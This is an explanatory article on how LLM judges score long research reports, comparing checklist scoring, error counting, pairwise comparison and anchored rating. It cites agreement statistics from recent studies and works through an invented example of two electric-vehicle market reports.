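# How an LLM judge should score long documents: checklists, error counting and pairwise comparison

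## What an LLM judge is asked to do with a long document

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) prompted to evaluate another system's text. Researchers first tested such judges mostly on short chatbot answers, but developers now also use them on documents of many pages, such as literature surveys, market analyses and medical reviews. Much of the recent work concerns deep research reports, which are long, cited documents that an AI system writes after searching many sources.

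A developer can ask an LLM judge to check a long report against a list of requirements, list every error it finds, or pick the better of two reports. The protocol is the form the judgment takes, and the criterion is the quality being judged, such as coverage, consistency or depth of analysis.

In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) put together 100 research tasks and a suite of judge prompts called DeepEval (unrelated to the software library of the same name). One task, shown on the project's website, is to write a report on the US electric vehicle market. The report must cover the market's size, growth and segments, then its drivers and obstacles, and then compare Tesla, BYD, Volkswagen's ID series and the Ford Mustang Mach-E on market share, production capacity and pricing in several regions. It should have clear sections, tables or charts, and cited data. A grader has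 to read the whole report, remember the figures from one chapter while reading the next, and judge whether the analysis is good.

### The cost of human graders

People can score long documents, but slowly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) paid about 2,260 US dollars for expert scores on 640 research documents, or about $3.50 a document, with at least two annotators scoring each one. But the annotators rated structure, presentation and bias, and did not check the subject matter exhaustively. Judgments that need subject expertise cost far more. The paper also uses a set of machine-written medical reviews, for which eight graduate students with a background in medicine or biology annotated reports on 30 topics. They earned roughly 100 yuan an hour and about 58,000 yuan in total, which implies some 580 hours of work, or 19 hours per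 topic. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees.

The work also has to be redone whenever a system changes. Wang and colleagues compared 17 systems on their 100 tasks, which makes 1,700 reports, each to be graded on several criteria. Comparing reports side by side takes even more work. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected reports from nine systems on 40 tasks, which makes 36 pairs per task and 1,440 in total. They obtained human preferences for 80 of these pairs and used an LLM judge to compare all 1,440.

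### What the judge receives and returns

Chen and colleagues divide a judging task into three parts. The instruction contains the original query, the protocol and any extras, such as a scoring guide or a reference report. The content is the document or documents to evaluate. The response is what the judge writes, usually a rationale followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

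DeepEval's prompts fit this pattern. For coverage, the judge receives the query, the checklist and the report, and returns a 0 or 1 for each item with a justification. For consistency, it receives the report and is told to go through it sentence by sentence. It returns a list of specific problems with quotations or locations, a total that must match the length of the list, and a short explanation. For depth of analysis, it receives the query and two reports, and returns a winner, sub-scores for both and a justification of under 80 words. In all three, the judge works only from the text in its prompt. Checking whether a cited web page supports a claim requires a judge with web access, and DeepEval has a separate procedure for that.

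### Three protocols and a rating scale

In checklist scoring, the judge marks each of n listed requirements 1 if the document meets it and 0 if it does not. The score is the share passed:

score = 100 × (number of items passed) / n

Wang and colleagues allow no partial credit. If an item calls for a name, a date and a valid link, a report that gives only the name and the date gets 0 for that item.

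In error counting, the judge lists concrete errors of a stated kind in one document, for instance contradictions or claims without a citation. The score falls with the number of errors, E. DeepEval's conversion table amounts to

score = 100 − 10 × (E/2, rounded up)

for up to 16 errors. A report with 17 errors still gets 20, and one with 18 or more gets 10.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two documents and says which is better on a criterion, or declares a tie. One comparison gives a preference and no score, so evaluators have to combine many of them. The simplest way is a win rate, which in DeepEval ignores ties:

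win rate = 100 × wins / (wins + losses)

Evaluators commonly have the judge compare each pair of documents twice, reversing their order the second time, because a judge may favour a document for its position in the prompt.

Anchored rating is the obvious alternative to all of these. The judge gives one document a number on a fixed scale whose levels have written descriptions (the anchors). On a scale from 1 to K, a rating r converts to

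score = 100 × (r − 1) / (K − 1)

so that Wu and colleagues' ratings from 1 to 5 become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Wang and colleagues tried giving each quality a single rating on a scale such as 0 to 10 and dropped the idea, since the judges matched people less than 60% of the time. In a slide presentation of the same work, Wang and colleagues put the figure for a 1–5 scale below 50%. Wu and colleagues kept anchored ratings, but their judge rates hundreds of narrow requirements, each with its own anchors, and that is a smaller thing to ask than one number for a report's whole consistency.

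The term "pointwise" can be misleading because it means only that the judge looks at one document at a time, which is true of checklist scoring, error counting and anchored rating. *LiveResearchBench* uses it for error counting and *CompareDR* uses it for anchored rating, so results for "pointwise" judging in one paper are weak evidence about the method used in the other.

There is also more than one way to get a verdict from a model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a judge gives a 40% probability to a rating of 3, 35% to 4 and 25% to 5. It will normally write "3", the most likely token, although the average weighted by probability is 3.85. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.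 Their tests used short answers. DeepEval and CompareDR use the written verdict.

### How large a thing is being judged

Criteria differ in granularity, the size of the unit on which a judge can decide them. The electric vehicle report offers examples at four sizes:

- A single claim. A sentence that states Ford's production capacity either has a source attached or lacks one, and the judge need look no further than the sentence and its citation.
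- A passage. To tell whether a sales forecast states its assumptions, the judge has to read the paragraph or two around it.
- A requirement of the task. The report must name the flagship models of all four makers. They may stand in four different chapters, and the judge has to collect them.
- The whole document. No one sentence settles whether the report is well organised or its analysis deep.

Contradictions fit this scheme awkwardly. Each one consists of two small claims, such as a growth rate of 12% in the summary and 9% in a later chapter, but the judge can find it only by considering the whole text. This seems the best reason for classing consistency as a report-level criterion, as Wang and colleagues do.

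The sizes also differ in how many separate criteria they yield. Of the 1,099 criteria in *CompareDR*, 669 concern whether a report does what its task requires, and only 98 concern its reasoning. It is easier to split a task into requirements than to split the quality of an argument into separate criteria. Evaluation suites have often covered only some of the sizes. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) compares six earlier suites and finds that only two, including DeepEval, assess coverage of the task, the factuality of single claims and the presentation of the report.

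The larger units are harder to judge in longer documents. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test judges on long documents because the evidence that judges work came mostly from short ones. In seven earlier tests, the average length of the judged texts ranged from 94 to 446 tokens. In LongJudgeBench the average is about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words if the text is English, and its scientific surveys average almost 29,000 tokens. The best judge set-up on LongJudgeBench reached an average accuracy of 67%.

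Checking whether a claim has a citation is no harder in a long report than in a short one, but there are more claims to check. The work of finding contradictions can grow faster than the number of claims, because it involves comparing claims with each other. A report with 50 factual claims has 1,225 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900, about sixteen times as many. Most pairs are unrelated, and no judge checks them one by one, but this growth helps explain why a judge's success on a 200-token answer is weak evidence of how well it will score a 10,000-token report.

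### Measuring a judge against people

A judge is usually tested on whether it reaches the same verdicts as people. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of judgments on which the judge and the human agree. The rate means little unless the reader knows what the evaluators counted, which may be checklist items, listed errors or preferences between two reports. Chen and colleagues count preferences wherever they can, even when the judge has given scores. Four reports on one query form six pairs, and the judge is right about a pair if its scores put the two reports in the same order as the human scores, or tie when the human scores tie.

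High agreement can come cheap. Suppose a human and a judge each mark the same 100 checklist items, with these invented results:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 84 | 6 |
| Human: fail | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 items, which looks good. But each of them passes 90% of the items, and two raters who did so at random would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

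κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If both raters had passed half the items and still agreed on 88%, pe would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.76.

Published figures show the same effect. In *LogicTree* (2026), which describes a tool for academic writing, two human annotators labelled 170 cases for global consistency and agreed on 97.06% of them, with a kappa of 0.750. Wu and colleagues' judge agreed with human preferences on 86.25% of report pairs, with a kappa of 0.746. The agreement rates differ by almost 11 points, but the kappas are nearly equal because the agreement expected by chance (pe) also differs. Solving the kappa formula for pe gives about 88%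 in the first case and 46% in the second.

When a judge scores several reports, evaluators often care mainly about the order. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version works with the difference d between the two ranks of each report. Without ties, for n reports, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Without ties, Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge swaps the top two of four reports and gets the rest right, Spearman's ρ is 0.8 and Kendall's τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Both measures ignore the level of the scores, so a judge that gives every report 20 points too many can still get a 1.

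### Two reports on electric vehicles

The protocols are easiest to compare on a single case. The query about the US electric vehicle market is real, and so are its eight checklist items, which in shortened form are:

1. The data are for the US market in the current year.
2. The report covers market size, growth rate and segmentation.
3. It identifies drivers, such as incentives, charging networks or consumer adoption.
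4. It identifies challenges, such as supply chains and cost pressures.
5. It compares the four makers on market share, production capacity and pricing.
6. It makes that comparison across several regions.
7. It identifies each maker's flagship models.
8. It discusses how the makers are adapting to competition and regulation.

The two reports that answer the query are invented:

| | Report A | Report B |
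|---|---|---|
| Length | 4,000 words | 16,000 words |
| Checklist items met | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Contradictions | 3 | 8 |

A reader who has been through both finds A's analysis deeper.

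## The case for checklists of yes-or-no questions

When a developer asks an LLM judge to rate a report's clarity from 1 to 5, the judge has to decide what clarity means and what separates a 3 from a 4. One judge may focus on the sentences and another on the order of the chapters. Supporters of checklists attribute much of the disagreement between judges to this vagueness. They propose breaking the quality into questions so narrow that any two competent judges will give the same answers. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether a sentence has any misspelled words, which leaves less room for interpretation than asking how well it follows the rules of grammar.

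A failed item shows the developer what is missing, which a rating of 3 does not. Checklists also avoid the position bias of pairwise comparison, as noted in *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes a software package for making and scoring checklists.

### Writing the items

Lee and colleagues first divide a broad quality into parts. For example, they divide the fluency of a summary into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. People do this step because language models tended to confuse similar qualities, such as fluency and coherence. People then write a few seed questions for each part, worded so that a yes always means better quality. GPT-4o adds questions from other angles and more detailed versions of the seeds. A filter then removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different quality or have a yes that doesn't mean better quality. For four qualities of a summary,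 15 seed questions grew into 113.

Those questions fit any summary, but most items for a research report have to come from its task, like the eight about electric vehicles. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people write all 2,593 items for 101 research tasks, with 20 to 43 items per task. One expert drafts the task and its items, a second sends them back for revision until satisfied, and a third makes the final changes. The experts are skilled at designing tasks but are not necessarily specialists in the subject. One draft item, for a report on the effects of social media, asked for "a few key areas" of impact, and two judges could easily disagree about what counts as a few. The final version requires at least five areas of society and lists examples.

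Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of the items affects agreement between the judge and human graders, which they measured by macro F1. For each label, such as "satisfied", precision is the share of the judge's uses that the humans confirm, and recall is the share of the humans' uses that the judge matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average F1 over the labels. Including short examples in the items raised macro F1 by one to three points, but having a language model rewrite the items with extra qualifiers and examples lowered it by about 20 points.

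Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their scores correlated slightly better with human ratings when GPT-4o had expanded the questions. But GPT-4o was adding new questions, which a filter then checked. In the other experiment, the model reworded items that three people had already settled, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that this changed their meaning.

### Judging each item

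A report that names three of the four makers' flagship models gets no credit from a strict yes-or-no question. Sharma and colleagues therefore let their judges answer "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", and compared this with binary marking, in which a partial success counts as a failure. The judges were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they marked reports from three deep research systems. Their macro F1 against human graders was 0.53–0.57 with three labels and 0.72–0.76 with two. The three systems ranked in the same order either way.

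Some of that gain is automatic, because merging two labels removes every dispute over which of them applies, even if no one judges better. Random guessing would also score higher, with a macro F1 of about 0.50 for two equally common labels, up from 0.33 for three. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the judges' average still rises from about 32% to 46%, so most of the gain remains. Splitting the flagship item into four, one per maker, would recover much of the lost detail.

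The developer also has to decide whether to ask the judge about one item at a time or all at once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to medical and scientific questions, with two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The study took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict, so its accuracy figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

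Putting all the items in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and affected the smaller judge much more than the larger one. The smaller judge became more lenient, accepting more items that the answer met but also more that it failed. This shift was largest for items in the early and middle parts of the list, so a checklist can have a position bias even though the judge sees only one document. Lee and colleagues had found no noticeable difference in a pilot test and grouped related questions together to save money.

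Many prompts also ask the judge to write a critique before the verdict, on the theory that reasoning first leads to a better decision. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the verdict before the critique worked best overall. This order produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and in seven of eight the critique supported the verdict more often than under the usual order. A possible explanation is that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then sticks to it. Asking for no critique made the verdicts most repeatable, but it leaves the developer with nothing to read when an item fails.

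The same experiments only partly support binary marking. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true or false with a rating from 0 to 10 for each item, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate in all four of its settings, but the smaller judge became more accurate in three of four. Ratings were also more stable than true-or-false answers when the judge repeated its work. Since each rating still concerned one narrow item, the results suggest that narrowing the question may matter more than limiting the answers to two.

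### Adding up the verdicts

With equal weights, report A on electric vehicles scores 75 and report B scores 100, which correctly reflects that B covers more of what the task required. The scores may surprise the reader who found A's analysis deeper, but the checklist has no items on depth. It also has none on contradictions, and B has eight of them to A's three.

Developers can give items different weights and add negative items, which describe faults. If v is the verdict on an item (1 or 0, or 0.5 for a partial success) and w is its weight, then

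score = 100 × (sum of w × v over all items) / (sum of the positive weights)

Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5, and reserve 4 and 5, positive or negative, for items they consider mandatory. In their social media example, covering five areas of society adds 5 points, mentioning a law or policy adds 3, and making sweeping claims about mental health without citations subtracts 4. A report that meets the first item, fails the second and partly meets the third scores 100 × (5 − 2) / 8, or 37.5. Under binary marking, the partial fault counts as no fault and the score rises to 62.5. Developers should know before relying on negative items that binary marking ignores partial faults as well as partial merits.

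If enough faults push the sum below zero, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, sets the score to 0. It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess an item, and by default leaves such items out of the score.

It is unclear whether elaborate weights are worth the trouble. Lee and colleagues used human ratings of a fifth of their summaries to learn a weight for each question, but rescoring the summaries with these weights improved the correlation with human ratings for only two of 12 judges. Weights still make sense when a developer knows that one requirement matters more than another, and this decision about the task needs no statistical support.

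A negative item also cannot show how often a fault occurs. If each of the eight electric vehicle items has a weight of 1, and we add an item with a weight of −1 for any report that contradicts itself, A's score falls from 75 to 62.5 and B's from 100 to 87.5. The gap is still 25 points, because the penalty is the same for three contradictions as for eight.

### Do judges agree more?

Lee and colleagues had 12 models judge 1,600 summaries and a set of conversational replies, using both the checklists and G-Eval, a widely used method that asks for one rating per quality. They measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for any number of judges. Alpha was higher with the checklists than with G-Eval, rising from 0.09 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on the replies. On the summaries, the three largest open models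 reached 0.67, while the three smallest reached 0.24.

Judges may agree more on checklists simply because they have fewer answers to choose from. To test this, Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to two levels, high and low. Across all 12 judges, this raised alpha on the summaries only from 0.09 to 0.11. For the large models, though, alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.32, over two fifths of the way to the checklist's 0.67. Narrow questions therefore improved agreement in their own right, but for the large models a good part of the gain came from having only two answers.

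The checklists also raised the judges' average Spearman correlation with human ratings, from 0.40 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.43 to 0.56 on the replies. On the summaries, GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large, the best judge, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. Checklists seem to help most when a judge handles ratings badly, so a developer whose judge already rates well should expect a smaller improvement.

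All of these texts were short. Lee and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions may work less well for longer texts, because the first half of a text can be clear and the second half muddled. They also found that very poor texts can fail nearly every question, which makes it hard to tell which of them are worse.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, apply checklists to longer, specialist work. Their 1,050 cases cover 11 tasks, such as summarising a lawsuit or writing a clinical note, and each comes with an answer by a human expert. Their scoring method, CLEAR, has three steps:

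1. Experts design or validate a checklist for the task. The one for lawsuits has 26 items, including the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy sought.
2. For each item, a language model extracts everything relevant from the expert's answer, and does the same for the answer under test. If it finds nothing, it writes "N/A".
3. A judge compares the two extracts for each item, in both directions.

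For the flagship item, if the expert names four models and the report names only three of them, the item counts towards precision because everything in the report's extract is also in the expert's. It does not count towards recall, because the report's extract lacks one of the expert's models. The score for the whole answer is the F1 of the share of items that count towards precision and the share that count towards recall.

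On four of the tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely about these comparisons, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.89. Comparing two extracts is easier than finding the relevant passages in a long report, which CLEAR does in a separate step. Language models produced some content for more than 67% of the required items, but the best of 11 models had an average F1 of only 26.8%. A simpler checklist that required only that an answer discuss the remedy would therefore pass many answers that get the remedy wrong.

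The drawback is that somebody has to write the expert answer. Before a model's report on this year's vehicle market can be graded, for example, someone must commission a human-written report on the same question.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested deep research reports without such answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge three systems' reports on 65 questions about AI research, using 931 weighted yes-or-no items. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, which is well short of the ideal that any two judges will answer alike.

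How often the judges disagreed depended on the subject of the item. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the items by keyword into overlapping groups and found that the judges disagreed on 14–15% of items about enumeration or depth, but on 27.9% of items about critical analysis. An item that asks whether a report critically examines the limits of a method can be answered yes or no, but it still contains the vague standard that the checklist was supposed to remove. Each depth item concerns one specific point that an expert had already written down, so the low disagreement on these items does not show that depth is easy to judge in general.

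Because of these differences, OpenAI's system scored 62.0 with Claude as judge and 77.1 with Gemini. Both judges ranked Google's system first and OpenAI's second, but the gap between them was statistically significant only with Claude. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same checklist.

### When a checklist adds little

If a judge gives the same verdict every time without a checklist, it may not need one. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with eight judges in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* Each judge assessed every case ten times without a checklist, and received one only if its verdicts varied too much. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, following six sets of instructions. This selective use significantly improved comparisons of two responses in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and instructions,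 but brought no significant improvement in ratings of single responses. No set of instructions was consistently the best.

Still, having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges in the comparisons. The judges answered the items and then gave their own overall verdict, whereas the protocol described here calculates the score from the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a checklist helps a judge reach a verdict than of how well the share of items passed works as a score.

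Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time from checklists that had moved a judge away from the human ratings. About 40% of the items in these lists were harmful, meaning the judge came closer to the human ratings without them. The harm from each was usually small. When the researchers inspected a sample of the harmful items, they found more than 85% usable, and most of the usable ones matched items that people had written for the same task. One explanation is that the human ratings were unreliable, so a sound item could look harmful because the annotators had not applied it. Their ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

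*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, provides stronger evidence against breaking up the judgment. It compared five ways of having a model apply a scoring guide. The simplest, giving the judge the whole guide in one call, did best overall. Two of the others tried to improve the prompt automatically and mostly failed, and the remaining two broke up the judgment.

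In the first of these, criteria decomposition, a model turned the guide into a tree of weighted sub-criteria. Error is the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. On school essays, decomposition raised GPT-4o's error from 11.9% to 15.5%. On a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. The essay result counts less against decomposition than it seems to, because the experts had given each essay one overall grade, and only a judge that forms an overall impression is doing the same task.

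The other method is close to checklist scoring. The judge marks each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks. Dev and colleagues tried it on answers to biology questions and on logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software interface. The table gives the average error, in percent:

| Judge | Biology answers, whole guide | Biology answers, item by item | Agent logs, whole guide | Agent logs, item by item |
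|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The guides for the biology questions were already lists of 1 to 22 items, so both methods used a checklist there and differed only in whether the judge scored the items together or one at a time. The three smaller models did better with one item at a time and the two larger ones did not, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a long list lowered performance more for the smaller of their judges.

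All five judges did worse on the agent logs when they scored item by item. This is a problem for supporters of checklists because the logs, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, are the closest thing in the study to a long report. The experts had scored how far each attempt got, from 0 to 6. The steps of an attempt depend on each other, and a judge that sees only one item at a time may miss that. The same could happen with a report whose later chapters build on its earlier ones, though none of these studies tested this.

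### The item that measures length

Yes-or-no questions suit some qualities in a short text but not in a long one. Lee and colleagues include an item on whether a reply is free of major grammatical errors, which is reasonable for the 15-word reply in their example. A developer might adapt it for a checklist on research reports as "The report contains zero grammar errors".

Suppose a careful writer makes one error per 5,000 words on average, and that the errors occur independently. The number of errors in a report then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a report of L words has none is

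P(pass) = e^(−L / 5,000)

A 10,000-word report passes with probability e^−2, or about 14%. At the same error rate, a report as long as A (4,000 words) passes 45% of the time, one as long as B (16,000 words) 4%, and the 15-word reply 99.7%. The writing is equally careful in every case, so the item mostly measures length.

It can even reverse the ranking of two writers. If B's author made half as many errors, one per 10,000 words, B would still pass only 20% of the time, less than half as often as A. A perfect judge would not fix this, because the question itself causes the problem.

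The same problem affects any item that requires something of every sentence or claim, such as "All figures have a source". Items that require at least one instance of something tend to favor longer reports, which have more chances to include it, and a writer can exploit this by padding. Most of the eight electric vehicle items are of this second kind.

A developer could replace "zero errors" with a limit, such as no more than one error per 2,000 words. That removes most of the dependence on length, but the judge then has to find and count the errors before it can answer. Reducing that count to a 0 or a 1 would discard useful information.

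## The case for counting errors

A checklist can only contain requirements that someone thought of in advance. Nobody would write a checklist item about whether the growth rate in the summary matches the one in chapter 4, because a report might give no growth rate, or give it only once. But a reader who notices two different rates can point to both sentences and know that at least one is wrong. Supporters of error counting therefore have the judge search for errors instead of answering a list of questions.

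Supporters of error counting also expect it to make the judge read more closely. A judge can rate a report's consistency 4 out of 5 after skimming it, but to list a contradiction it has to quote the two sentences that conflict. *EVA-Score* (2024), a paper on scoring long summaries, argues that broad ratings miss small differences in information even when the prompt is detailed.

A list of quoted claims also helps readers trace which passage supports which sentence, which a single score for the whole report doesn't do. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this tracing is the main effort in checking a machine-written report. It also argues that the main danger is less isolated false facts than scientific-looking text whose links to its evidence are weak, missing or misleading.

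Some evidence suggests that scoring fact by fact works better than giving a broad rating. The EVA-Score method splits a summary into single facts and matches them against a reference summary. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.71, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step and then gave a rating. But the human annotators had also listed facts and calculated how many matched, so their scores measured the same thing as EVA-Score's. In a fairer test, annotators simply chose the better of two summaries. EVA-Score made the same choice 79% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, though a figure that low suggests something was wrong with how GPT-4o made the comparison.

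### Where the method comes from

Error counting was standard practice in machine translation before LLM judges existed. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2014, an annotator compares a translation with the original, highlights each error, and labels it with a severity and a type, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology. A program then calculates the translation's overall score from these labels, so the annotator never chooses one.

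Many later studies took their weights from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which defines major errors as actual mistakes of translation or grammar and minor errors as smaller imperfections. Neutral marks record personal taste. A minor error adds 1 point to the penalty, a major one usually adds 5, and a passage too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors adds 25. The study dropped a further level, "critical", because what counts as critical often depends on the context.

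If w is the weight of an error and L is the number of words, then

score = 100 × (1 − (sum of w over all errors) / L)

*LQM* (2026) uses this formula with weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors, and sets negative scores to 0. A 200-word translation with three minor errors and two major ones has a penalty of 13 and a score of 93.5.

The weights are conventions, but they can change a ranking. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared several sets of weights on repeated random samples of 5,000 translations. The rankings were most stable with weights of 1, 5 and 10. That is a reason to trust that a ranking will hold on another sample, but it doesn't show that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one.

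LLM judges adopted nearly the whole procedure. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes how the model receives the annotators' guidelines and lists the errors, and a program turns the list into a score. A widely used prompt, GEMBA-MQM, adds three worked examples. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) applied the human annotators' weights unchanged to the errors that its model found. *MQM-APE* (2024) adds up the weighted errors without dividing by length, and caps the total penalty at 25. The cap and the lack of a length adjustment do little harm when the text is a sentence or two. In a long report, however, five major errors would reach the limit, so a report with five would get the same score as one with fifty.

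Human annotators don't always agree on what counts as an error. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), a Korean study, had two people independently annotate 100 passages. Their scores correlated at 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and only 0.34 for style. Error counting therefore still has the vagueness that checklists were supposed to remove, and it seems to work better for conflicting figures than for clumsy prose.

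### From a fault to a score

Applied to a research report, the procedure has six steps:

1. Find. The judge goes through the report looking for faults of the stated kind. Some methods first split the text into single claims and check each one. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that an incomplete set of claims compromises the fact-checking, since nobody checks a claim that isn't on the list.
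2. Quote. The judge copies the faulty words exactly. A program can then search the report for them and reject any error whose quotation doesn't appear there.
3. Classify. The judge gives each error a type and a severity.
4. Remove duplicates. The judge or a program merges entries that describe the same fault.
5. Weight. A program assigns points by severity, or 1 point to every error.
6. Convert. The program turns the total into a score, with or without dividing by length.

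A quotation has to include the words that limit a claim. If a report says "sales will double if the tax credit survives" and the judge quotes only "sales will double," it can make a careful forecast look reckless. When the judge used by Wu and colleagues requests a fact check, it must provide an unbroken excerpt that keeps the relevant qualifications, and a program attaches the full paragraph.

Removing duplicate errors can change the score a good deal. Suppose a report gives the growth rate as 12% in the summary, 9% in chapter 3 and 12% again in chapter 6. Two pairs of sentences conflict, but the author made one mistake. A judge that counts each conflicting pair finds two errors, and every further mention of 12% adds another. It seems fairer to count the disagreement once and list all the places where it occurs.

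A program can detect duplicates by measuring how similar two entries are in meaning, but someone has to set the threshold. *EVA-Score* tests this on facts, which raise the same problem as errors. A strict threshold of 0.60 kept 7.5% of the candidate facts. A looser one of 0.75 kept 36.8%, but accuracy among those kept fell from 51% to 41%. The method uses 0.65, and an analysis of its mistakes still lists the fixed threshold as one cause.

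### Errors inside and outside the report

A judge can find contradictions and uncited claims using only the report. For an uncited claim, it first has to decide whether the claim needs a citation; the statement that Ford makes cars, for example, does not. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of three open-source research systems, makes this decision a separate step, in which a model picks out the sentences that need a citation before the search for mistakes begins.

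A false claim about BYD's production capacity can look just like a true one, even with a link attached. Wu and colleagues instruct their judge not to treat a link as proof. For each criterion, the judge can trigger one narrow fact check, and only if the result could change the rating. This limit saves money, but the judge is unlikely to check a false claim that seems plausible.

Such errors are common. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026) found citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system. A judge without web access would miss most of the bad citations, so a low error count from such a judge isn't good evidence that the facts are right. *DEER* (2025) uses rubric items to assess the report's quality and separate measurements to verify its information.

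Access to the evidence doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested automatic methods that compare a summary with its source, using science fiction, legal texts and scientific papers. The methods gave different scores to summaries that meant the same thing. They were also less reliable for dense claims that resembled many parts of the source, and research reports contain many such claims.

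Flaws of argument are harder to classify. *RubricAtlas* (2026) lists ten, including calculations readers cannot check and conclusions that go further than their support. Two judges, working without web access, largely agreed on which research systems overstated their conclusions more often (a correlation of 0.91), but on individual questions their kappa never exceeded 0.29 for any flaw. One judge flagged uncheckable calculations on 32.9% of the questions and the other on 13.0%. Averages over many reports may therefore help compare systems even when the list of flaws for a single report depends heavily on the judge. The judges were also more consistent on flaws visible in the report than on those that can require outside knowledge.

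### Longer texts, shorter lists

Error counting works on long reports only if a judge finds errors in a long text about as well as in a short one. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, tested this with translations that human annotators had marked up under MQM. They gave LLM judges the same translations as segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average), as whole documents (507 tokens), and as groups of five documents joined together (2,713 tokens). Since the translations were the same at each size, the total number of errors should have been the same too.

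The judges found fewer errors when they received more text at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when it marked a whole document at once, but about 1,000 in total when it marked a document segment by segment. Domhan and Zhu suggest this is because models rarely encounter long responses. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of the replies were shorter than 516 tokens, and a full list of errors can easily be longer than that.

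They then tried several remedies. Giving the judge five worked examples of about the same length as the text barely helped, and asking it for an overall score as well as a list didn't help with long texts. Focus Sentence Prompting, in which the judge receives the whole document but marks only one sentence per call, worked much better. So did training GPT-4o further on human annotations of texts in all three sizes.

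Domhan and Zhu tested six judges and published running times and errors found per second for two of them. Multiplying these figures gives the approximate error counts in the table. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that the judge puts in the same order as the human annotators.

| Judge and prompt | Errors found, single documents | Errors found, groups of five | Ranking accuracy, single documents | Ranking accuracy, groups of five |
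|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary prompt | 64,000 | 23,000 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one sentence at a time | 120,000 | 116,000 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary prompt | 73,000 | 37,000 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one sentence at a time | 148,000 | 142,000 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

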